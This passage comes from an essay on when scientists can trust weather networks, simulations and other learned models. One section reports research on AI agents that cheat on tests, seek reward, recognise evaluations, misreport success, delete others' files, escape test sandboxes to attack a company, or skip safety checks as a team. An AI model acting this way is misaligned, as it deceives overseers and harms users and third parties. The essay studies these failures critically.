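A network can also predict extremely well by a method that differs from the one scientists would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen before, it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation,

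F = G m₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To test whether the network had learned this law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces. They reasoned that a network already working with Newtonian quantities would need few examples to get the forces right everywhere. The network's predictions were poor. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted these predictions, and it found a different, nonsensical one for each of five groups of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass but not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

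The experiment measures what the network readily learns next, which may differ from what it computes when it predicts an orbit. Vafa and colleagues chose it over a probe because, if several descriptions of the planet's state can be read from the activations, a probe can't show which one the network uses.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the network failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, which it never did well. Liu's team supplied ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to make long predictions more stable. The information a probe could read from the network's activations then depended on how many past positions the network received. With only the last two, a probe could read the gravitational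 force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. With a hundred, the R² for the force was lower, at about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse was 0.998.

The second network seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. It was more accurate than the first because using a hundred positions averages out the noise. A scientist who chose between the networks by their test scores would therefore pick the one that doesn't represent forces.

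The difference should matter if something knocks the planet off course. The earlier positions would then belong to an ellipse that the planet has left, so a network that continued that ellipse would be wrong. A network that worked from the last two positions would recover once both came after the disturbance. Liu's team speculates about, rather than demonstrates, such advantages in unfamiliar conditions. They also acknowledge that they found the forces and ellipses only because they knew what to look for.

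Another option is to learn a readable model from the start. WSINDy, a method described in 2025 in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, searches data for the equations behind them. It recovered known equations of atmospheric physics from a global data set that included real observations, though it still has trouble with realistic models of the wind. The terms in its equations have physical meanings, as a simulation's do, so meteorologists can check them one by one.

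### What would justify trust beyond the tests?

Even if mechanistic interpretability succeeded completely and we knew everything about how a network computes its output, we could still lack the knowledge of the target system needed to tell when that output will be wrong. For example, we know exactly how a straight line fitted to the first second of a stone's fall produces its predictions, but nothing in its formula shows that they will soon be far off. To know that, we need to know a fact about stones, that they accelerate as they fall.

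Knowing the model's mechanism still helps, because it shows which knowledge of the target is relevant. Suppose interventions confirmed that GraphCast estimates Arctic sea ice from the season and the air temperature, and uses the estimate in its forecasts. A polar scientist could then point out that ice is now thinner than in most of the training years, so the same temperatures may go with less ice. Forecasters would know to check the model's Arctic forecasts in low-ice years, before a bad forecast revealed the problem. Without the explanation, they would have to guess which of the many changes since 1979 might matter.

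An explanation of a model's inner workings can justify trusting it in untested conditions only if the explanation remains faithful in those conditions. In the Hurricane Ida experiment, moderate changes to the cyclone feature gave sensible results but larger ones produced an impossible storm, so an explanation based on ordinary storms might fail for a record-breaking one. Researchers could look for early signs of this, for instance by checking whether the feature stops rising once storms become stronger than any in the training data.

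The explanation also has to be complete enough that no part of the network outside it can change the answer. Dictionaries leave a remainder, the difference between the real activations and the sum of the features. MacMillan and Ouellette added this remainder back unchanged at every step so that GraphCast would work normally, so their features don't account for everything the forecast may depend on. Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside their explanation, and their network performed better. None of the GraphCast studies reports a test like that. Such a test would also have to include unusual inputs, because a part that does nothing in ordinary weather might control the forecast in an extreme storm, just as a small sticker can activate a hidden exception in a network that reads road signs.

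Finding a fault in a model requires much less understanding than showing that the model is reliable. Engineers fixed the instability at the poles without explaining the rest of the network, and a hospital can stop using a diagnostic network once it discovers that the network relies on notes in the margins. But researchers who can explain a quarter of a model's answers, and find nothing wrong with them, have learned little about the rest.

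## Models that are optimised against their tests and that act

People have to rely on tests for the parts of a model that nobody can explain. Meteorologists who test a weather simulation make three obvious assumptions that they rarely state. They assume that the program works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, that no process has selected for errors that look like successes, and that using a forecast doesn't change the weather. These assumptions are safe for the IFS, because it runs the same code on last year's storms as on tonight's and observations soon expose its wrong forecasts. All three can fail for a general-purpose AI system, especially when it works as an agent, carrying out a task through a series of its own actions.

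### The best of a hundred bridges

An engineering firm has 100 designs for a footbridge. Each would hold exactly 50 tonnes, but the firm doesn't know this. It estimates the strength of each design with a test whose standard error is 1 tonne, and picks the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 random values from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen design will seem to hold about 52.5 tonnes. The test is unbiased, since the scores of all 100 designs average about 50, but by picking the highest score the firm has picked the design whose strength the test overestimated most.

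Searching more designs inflates the winner's score further, though slowly. The score is too high by about 1.5 tonnes with 10 designs, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million.

Choosing the design with the best score still helps if the designs really differ in strength. Suppose their true strengths also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, and the winning design scores about 3.5 tonnes above average. Half the variance in the scores comes from real differences, so on average half of that lead is real. The firm gets a bridge about 1.8 tonnes stronger than average, with a score that overstates its strength by about 1.8 tonnes.

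Testing the winner again corrects the overstatement, because the new errors are independent of the old ones. A held-out test works the same way. But a retest doesn't correct an error that repeats. Suppose the firm scores its designs with a program that ignores wind, and this gives one design in a thousand a much better score than it deserves. A set of 100 designs has about a 10% chance of including such a design, and a set of 10,000 almost certainly includes one. That design will probably win, and running the program again will give it the same score.

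### Training against a grader

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with checkable outcomes. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and the training program changes the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of automatic checks on a computer program, or another network that predicts human ratings. Over many rounds, this is a very wide search for whatever scores well. An attempt that fools the grader scores as high as one that does the job, so training makes both more common.

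AIFS's blurred forecasts are a mild example of the same thing, since they score well on squared error without looking like real weather. But AIFS can't alter the observations that forecasters score it against, whereas a coding agent may be able to edit the checks on its own program.

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what would score well and acts accordingly. A well-known program for a boat-racing game was reward hacking when it circled around collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a reward. A coding model would be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considered faking the result of a check, concluded that the grader would probably notice, and so wrote the program properly. From the outside,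 it would look the same as a model that wrote the program properly because the user asked it to.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its developers or its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finished work. Both copies then did coding tasks that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The second copy should break the promise more often than the first if the model follows its developers, and less often if it follows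 its grader.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

The researchers found a similar trend with arbitrary preferences about coding style, such as double quotation marks. The model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little. This was the average over 14 coding tests, and the strength of the trend varied between them. The researchers also examined OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a copy trained in how to cheat. The average shift towards the grader was 33 points for the original and 86 for the copy.

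The o3 versions lacked the safety training that a released model gets, so these results concern what reinforcement learning does on its own. Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Meinke's view that today's models are nearly all reward-seeking goes further than these two experiments can support.

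Still, the o3 result shows a weakness in ordinary tests of behaviour. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers and one that follows the grader both pass. The test isn't severe in Mayo's sense, because it would probably not have revealed that a model was following the grader instead of the developers. The two models would behave differently only where the grader is absent or easy to fool, which is also where people most need the model to behave well.

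### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Biologists describe natural selection with the Price equation, which also applies to training. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Imagine that half of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.05, so the trait's share rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. (This assumes a simplified kind of training that repeats attempts in proportion to their reward.)

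The calculation applies even if the grader does not reward the trait itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial model. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality, and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not spread.

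How common a trait becomes depends on how common it was at the start and how strongly training selects for it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this to updating a prior probability in Bayesian statistics. In the example above, each round multiplies the odds of the trait by 60/40, or 1.5. Even if only one attempt in a hundred showed the trait at first, more than half would after twelve rounds.

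*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a method for measuring such pressures in real training runs. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind of task in a hundred gets only about a hundredth of the training, while working out what the grader checks may help with all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

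If that is right, training on more varied examples could backfire, even though it can make weather networks more trustworthy. FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones in one ocean better when its training included strong cyclones from others. More varied reinforcement learning may also make a model better at its tasks, but partly by making it better at predicting how graders will score it.

### Counting the cheats

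Researchers can measure some of the resulting behaviour directly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a forbidden boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

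| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models could easily change in a repeat. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. The two Google models in the table have very different scores, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

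Cheating can make a model look much more capable than it is. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Strict instructions with a list of forbidden actions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with a warning than without one.

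Kouremetis contrasts these figures with an earlier review by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of the records from one cybersecurity benchmark. Newer models and a more thorough search may each explain part of the difference. NIST's staff confirmed every case their software flagged, but the agency warned that the software could have missed others.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds for the same reason. It has a language model read the full record of each run and look for actions that break the rules or go beyond the task. Asking the tested model is no substitute, because *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the Institute's cybersecurity tests cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

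### When a model can tell it is being tested

In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Training could produce similar behaviour in a language model without anyone intending it, if the model can tell tests from real use and has learned to treat them differently.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of AI systems in tests and 333 of AI systems in real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored the answers by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' closed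 model families, the newest model did best.

Every model that judged the records rated those produced by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues found that which model produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements, so carelessly mixing records from different models could change the ranking.

They measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether models do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could tell test prompts from real ones using the activations of all six models examined. As with GraphCast's sea ice, a distinction that probes can detect in the activations may have no effect on the output.

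Evidence about the effect is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested also changed its safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study of open models in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested hardly changed the answers. A model might behave better in a test than in real use because someone is judging it, or worse because nothing in a simulated environment has real consequences.

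A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases it treats as real and 2% of those it treats as tests, and recognises 80% of tests. The misbehaviour rate in tests will be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. If the model never mistakes real use for a test, the rate in use will be 10%. Running more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 3.6% rate. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't help, because the model can distinguish most test cases from real use.

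This has already affected at least one safety assessment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The evaluator had established only that good behaviour in that test would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, not that the model was unsafe.

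### Errors that change the next situation

An agent's wrong action changes the situation in which it takes the next one, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may do no harm if the user ignores it. An agent with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step of a 100-step task takes one wrong step per task on average if it recovers immediately every time. But the first mistake may lead into situations unlike any in its training, and if every later step is then wrong too, the average is 37. Testing the agent on separate steps, taken from records of skilled people's work, would give an error rate of 1% in both cases.

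Errors also build up from step to step within an AIFS forecast, but they don't affect the atmosphere, and the next forecast starts from new observations. The agent that deleted another team's file changed the target itself, and later observations could not restore the file.

For the same reason, testing an agent can do damage. Faisal reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Meinke attributes the attack to reward-seeking, since training had surely never rewarded hacking into Hugging Face, but the agents were pursuing a high score. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety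 tests*, published in August, describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

Evaluators therefore face a trade-off that weather forecasters don't. They can protect the outside world by cutting the agent off from it, but this makes the test less like real use and may make it easier for the agent to distinguish the two. If they give the agent real accounts and internet access, they learn more about how it will behave, at the risk of letting it do the harm they were testing for.

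### Safe agents in an unsafe team

Companies increasingly have several agents work together, and a test of one agent may be a poor guide to how the team behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers. The agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

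The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

So the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs, which means they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points or less for two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, so neither its ability nor its result on one task predicted how a team of its copies would behave on another.

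Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have seen in bystanders who each leave it to others to help. Agents in a team were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. Users often want an agent to keep to its own part of the work, but here no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

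Adding a group chat or having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. The experiment covers only Anthropic's models and forces a choice that many real jobs don't, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other work. But it clearly shows that a system can fail its tests even when each part passes its own, as can happen with the interacting components of a climate model.

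### How far the older methods still work

None of these problems is entirely new, because modellers also adjust simulations to do well in tests. When two errors in a climate model cancel, tuning may have selected that combination because it scored well. A team that tries 100 settings of its cloud parameters and reports the best score overstates its model's quality, just as the bridge firm does. Testing against fresh observations is a good remedy in both cases.

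Unlike some learned models, a simulation can't detect when it is being tested. A cloud parameter can't hold information about who will evaluate the forecast, so tuning can't produce a simulation that forecasts well only for evaluators. The modellers know how others will judge their work, and they may choose a flattering comparison, as with the weak baselines in fluid dynamics. But other scientists can repeat the comparison with a stronger baseline, and the simulation won't behave differently for them.

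Another reason for optimism is that researchers can measure cheating, and some developers have made it rare. Højmark and colleagues' method can detect reward-seeking even in models that behave well in ordinary tests. These measurements are most useful when developers don't train against them. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs, and a monitor detects the cheating in 16% of runs and misses it in the other 4%. If developers penalise what the monitor detects, detected cheating might fall to 0.5% while the undetected 4% remains. Detected cheating would have fallen by 97%, but total cheating by only 78%, to 4.5%, and the monitor would miss most of what remained. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a related warning from the UK AI Security Institute that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

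Monitoring models in use avoids some of these difficulties, because the cases are real and include situations that no test designer thought of. Weather services do the equivalent when they score live forecasts every day. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. In one session, an agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

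A rate of 2% means roughly 170 of the 8,600 sessions, which is enough to study what went wrong and check whether a new version does better. Monitoring is much less effective against rare failures. If an agent did something disastrous once in 100,000 sessions, there would be only about an 8% chance of seeing it in 8,600. A reward-seeking agent may also treat the monitor as another grader and behave well wherever it expects to be monitored. Reviewing records afterwards can't prevent the first disaster, so before people know how an agent will behave, they need to limit its ability to take actions that can't be undone.

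## Trusting the people and institutions that produce the model

Somebody has to run a model's tests, read the monitoring records and decide what an agent may do. Most users never see this work, so they rely on what the model's builders and testers tell them. The same is true of simulations. Most meteorologists haven't read the code of the IFS, and neither have farmers who plan a harvest around its forecasts.

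Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed computational reliabilism in *Grounds for trust* to explain when such a person has good grounds for believing a simulation's result. On their account, we are justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to give true results. Nobody has to follow every step of the calculation. They adapted this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but a good cup from a good machine gives us reason to expect another.

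In Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer has no idea whether the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too lenient for science, because it can't account for the effort scientists put into checking their methods. They still allow us to rely on a simulation without following its calculations, but they require a researcher who cites a checking procedure as a reason for trust to be able to say why that procedure is any good.

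### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four sources of a simulation's reliability. The first is verification and validation, which they rank above expert opinion because these methods rely on mathematics.

The second is agreement between different models. Durán and Formanek's example is Marco Ajelli and colleagues' comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people through a realistic network of contacts. The other, GLEaM, divided the population into regions linked by travel and assumed that people within a region mix evenly. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but GLEaM's epidemic infected 5 to 10% more of the population, which the researchers attributed to the even mixing. The agreement is some evidence that the timing doesn't depend on how a model represents contacts. The comparison couldn't have exposed an error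 in the starting conditions, which were the same in both.

A history of successful and failed use helps modellers choose their techniques. Someone who builds a new climate model with the Arakawa operator benefits from decades of other people's experience with it. Winsberg, borrowing from the philosopher Ian Hacking, argues that simulation techniques earn credentials over time, much as laboratory instruments do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that merely running a simulation doesn't vindicate it.

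Finally, experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall in a plausible range. Ajelli's team, for instance, expected a mismatch of about the size they found. Durán and Formanek consider expertise a rather weak source on its own, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. But they also say that climate scientists have to rely on it more than on validation, because data are scarce. That scarcity also makes it harder to correct the experts' judgement with observations.

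### Accurate, and still not believable

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to learned models and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. Technical indicators include accuracy, error rates and data handling. Scientific indicators concern how well the model draws on established concepts, theories and expertise. Social indicators come from how a wider community debates, repeats and accepts or rejects the results.

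Durán's main example shows why technical indicators aren't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without a criminal conviction, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the network would give the person from the second group the higher score about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. The network had evidently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

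Wu and Zhang took this as support for a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals". Durán answers that facial features don't justify believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network is. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any research on these. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". A purely statistical model may still have value, since researchers may be able to connect its results to existing knowledge afterwards.

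That happened with a drug for COVID-19. In 2020 Peter Richardson and colleagues used a system from BenevolentAI to search for existing medicines that might help, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system had a better scientific basis than the face classifier because it organised known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. Other doctors objected that baricitinib could weaken the body's defence against viruses, which would be dangerous for patients with poor immunity. Richardson's team accepted that this limited their result and added new functions to the system in response. Further laboratory work supported the drug, and doctors learned from the debate which patients the result applied to.

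A model's reliability can also depend on where it is used. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best.

The account includes no method for combining the indicators. A model might have an excellent test score, a weak scientific basis and a divided community of experts, and Durán offers no rule for deciding whether to believe it. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, concede that computational reliabilism doesn't specify how the indicators fit together or for what range of cases a model is reliable. Someone has to work that out for each model. Users of the cloud network that failed in a climate four degrees warmer, for example, needed to know the range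 of cases in which it was reliable.

### Do good builders make a good model?

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that trust in the makers doesn't simply pass to what they make. Even if the theory of optics is beyond doubt, a particular telescope can have a badly ground lens. They want trust in a simulation to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory together, and warn that without these it risks becoming "little more than unmoored speculation". In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) lists this transmission problem as one of three major challenges to the view.

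A maker's record is evidence about its next product if its products are alike. If 95 of a workshop's last 100 telescopes were good, we have reason to expect the next one to be good before anyone looks through it. But learned models from the same maker often aren't alike. In Gray Swan's tests, for instance, two Google DeepMind models cheated at very different rates. So the builders' competence is weaker evidence for a learned model than for a telescope, and each new version needs its own tests.

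Alvarado's other two challenges concern the artefact itself. First, its reliability depends on internal features that a list of outside indicators may miss. Second, people may be unable to tell how or why it goes wrong. Suppose two thermometers each fail on 1% of days, but one goes blank when it fails and the other shows a plausible but wrong temperature. Only the first thermometer's owner can tell when to look for another one.

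Durán uses the Therac-25 as an example of unreliability. This radiation therapy machine's software gave some patients massive overdoses. The operators didn't know how to interpret its cryptic error messages, and no independent mechanism stopped the beam. Paul Humphreys argues that a few egregious errors can be reason enough to stop trusting an algorithm, even if they are too rare to affect its error rate.

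Rathkopf replies to Alvarado that it is enough to know the conditions under which a model fails. That doesn't help with failures nobody has seen yet, but a user can limit the damage from those without understanding the cause. An independent cut-off on the Therac-25 would have done this.

Durán and Formanek raise a further difficulty themselves. A simulation of Schelling's segregation model starts from a random arrangement of residents. If the program that supplies the random numbers favours some arrangements without anyone noticing, the results are untrustworthy. That program therefore has to be reliable too, and so do the tests people use to check it and the reasoning behind those tests. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends. Symons and Horner had the same worry about programs that check other programs.

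The chain of trust can end with something people can check independently of the earlier links, such as whether it rained on the day a forecast named. One correct forecast proves little, but thousands give people reason to trust the next one without assuming anything about the quality of the code. A projection for 2100 can't yet be checked this way, so people who rely on it have to trust more of the chain.

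### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Scientists have long had ways of relying on things they don't individually understand. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, concludes that trust in deep learning is neither trust in instruments nor trust in experts.

Some instruments work through a physical process that operates whether or not the user understands it. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas atom, a strong electric field makes that electron knock others loose, and the avalanche produces a current. Seventeenth-century astronomers likewise had good reason to trust their telescopes, although no theory available to them explained how the lenses worked. They could test where a telescope was dependable, and then rely on the glass to keep bending light in the same way.

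Duede puts simulations in a different class, because they carry out a procedure that people designed. We trust them if we know which principles the procedure applies and when those principles hold. A person could justify each step of the IFS's arithmetic, even though nobody could do it all by hand in a lifetime.

A neural network isn't physically linked to its target the way a Geiger counter is linked to radiation, and nobody can say which principles its weights implement. Duede doesn't think a good test score is enough to justify trusting it either, because networks that score equally well can behave differently in use.

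A learned model may differ less from a thermometer than this suggests. The weights of AIFS stay fixed, much as mercury keeps expanding at the same rate, and forecasters can learn the model's limits by trial. But a thermometer that works at 10 and 30 degrees will almost certainly work at 35, and a learned model may not extrapolate as reliably. When FourCastNet was trained without strong cyclones, it handled moderate ones but predicted that stronger ones would weaken.

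Experts are different again because they have reasons that other experts can examine. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still accept a theorem because its author is well regarded and reviewers have approved the paper. These indirect reasons count only because somebody has checked the proof itself. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that a chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". Even if a neural network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them as mathematicians examine a proof.

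Some of this has changed since 2022. Duede wrote that interpretability research wasn't trying to find the general rules a network follows, and a year later Nanda and colleagues published such a rule for the network that adds modulo 113. Language models also write out arguments. Their accounts of their own workings can be false, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding by the schoolbook method, which it had not used. But people can check a proof in Lean without knowing how the model found it. Duede's obstacle disappears for answers that people can check this way, though it remains for forecasts and medical risk scores.

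Duede thinks scientists can still justify their trust in neural networks by observing and experimenting on the networks themselves, as they would with any unfamiliar object. He also thinks philosophers haven't yet worked out what this kind of justification involves.

### Someone who can answer for it

Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, thinks the problem is one between people. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and many philosophers hold that only trust makes this possible. Trust in this sense is more than reliance. We can rely on a rope and be disappointed if it snaps, but only a person can betray us. A physicist trusts a colleague to have followed the agreed procedures and reported the measurements honestly, and can blame the colleague if they didn't.

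Scientists can rely on an instrument they don't understand if they can trust someone who does, as a biologist trusts the engineers who know how a microscope works. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this arrangement fails for neural networks because no one fully grasps how they reach their results, so no one can take informed responsibility for them. She describes a small colourful sticker, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. Even specialists don't fully understand why it works so well.

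She thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientists' present habits well. But they explain only why scientists may rely on an opaque program, not who is responsible for it. She also considers whether a scientist and a program could together count as one responsible agent. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if the human can monitor how the instrument is working, which nobody can fully do with a large network. Andy Clark drops that condition, but then the human is responsible for something they can't oversee.

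Peters (2024) replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientific conclusions are always somewhat uncertain, even when only humans are involved, so demanding full transparency from AI may hold it to an unusually high standard. *Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample from scientific practice and denies that AI raises any new problem for trust between researchers.

Koskinen is right that somebody should be answerable, but her condition for it seems too strict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Its makers could still answer for the purity of the tablets and the honesty of their reports. Similarly, an engineer can't vouch for every weight in AIFS but can vouch that 2023 was kept out of the training data. If that were false, the engineer would have let other scientists down in the way Koskinen has in mind.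 It therefore matters whether anyone would find out that the claim was false.

### Who checks, and what happens after a failure

Imbert argues in *The Multidimensional Epistemology of Computer Simulations* (2019) that validating a simulation means making sure the whole inquiry is likely to give correct answers. Errors can come from a single flipped bit, a wrong algorithm, or the way a scientific community takes up the results, so how well people catch them depends partly on how institutions organise the work.

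Weather forecasting is unusually open to checking. Forecasters issue their forecasts before the weather happens, and rival centres and outsiders can score them against the same observations. ECMWF couldn't have hidden its learned model's poor forecasts of hurricane strength in 2025. It introduced a correction a year later.

Biologists have created similar conditions artificially with CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 for programs that predict protein structures. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not made public, or are about to measure. Competitors receive only the amino acid sequences and submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing which team made each prediction. Teams therefore can't train on the answers or withdraw bad predictions after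 the answers are published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100, which convinced many biologists who would have doubted a company's own announcement. But CASP results are evidence only about what the contest tests, and they couldn't have revealed that AlphaFold 3 would leave ATP in a binding site that no longer binds it.

Engineers often have to decide before any such test is possible. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a program that its developers had tested on pieces hundreds of times smaller. The program predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed it was exaggerated. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

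The 2008 version of NASA's standard for models and simulations called for teams to grade a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the robustness of the results, the history of the model's use and the qualifications of the people involved. That list includes all four of Durán and Formanek's sources. The person making the decision sees the grades, but a low grade doesn't bar anyone from using the simulation. ASME's standard for medical devices goes further in one respect, by calling for more evidence when the model has more influence on a decision and when an error would do more harm.

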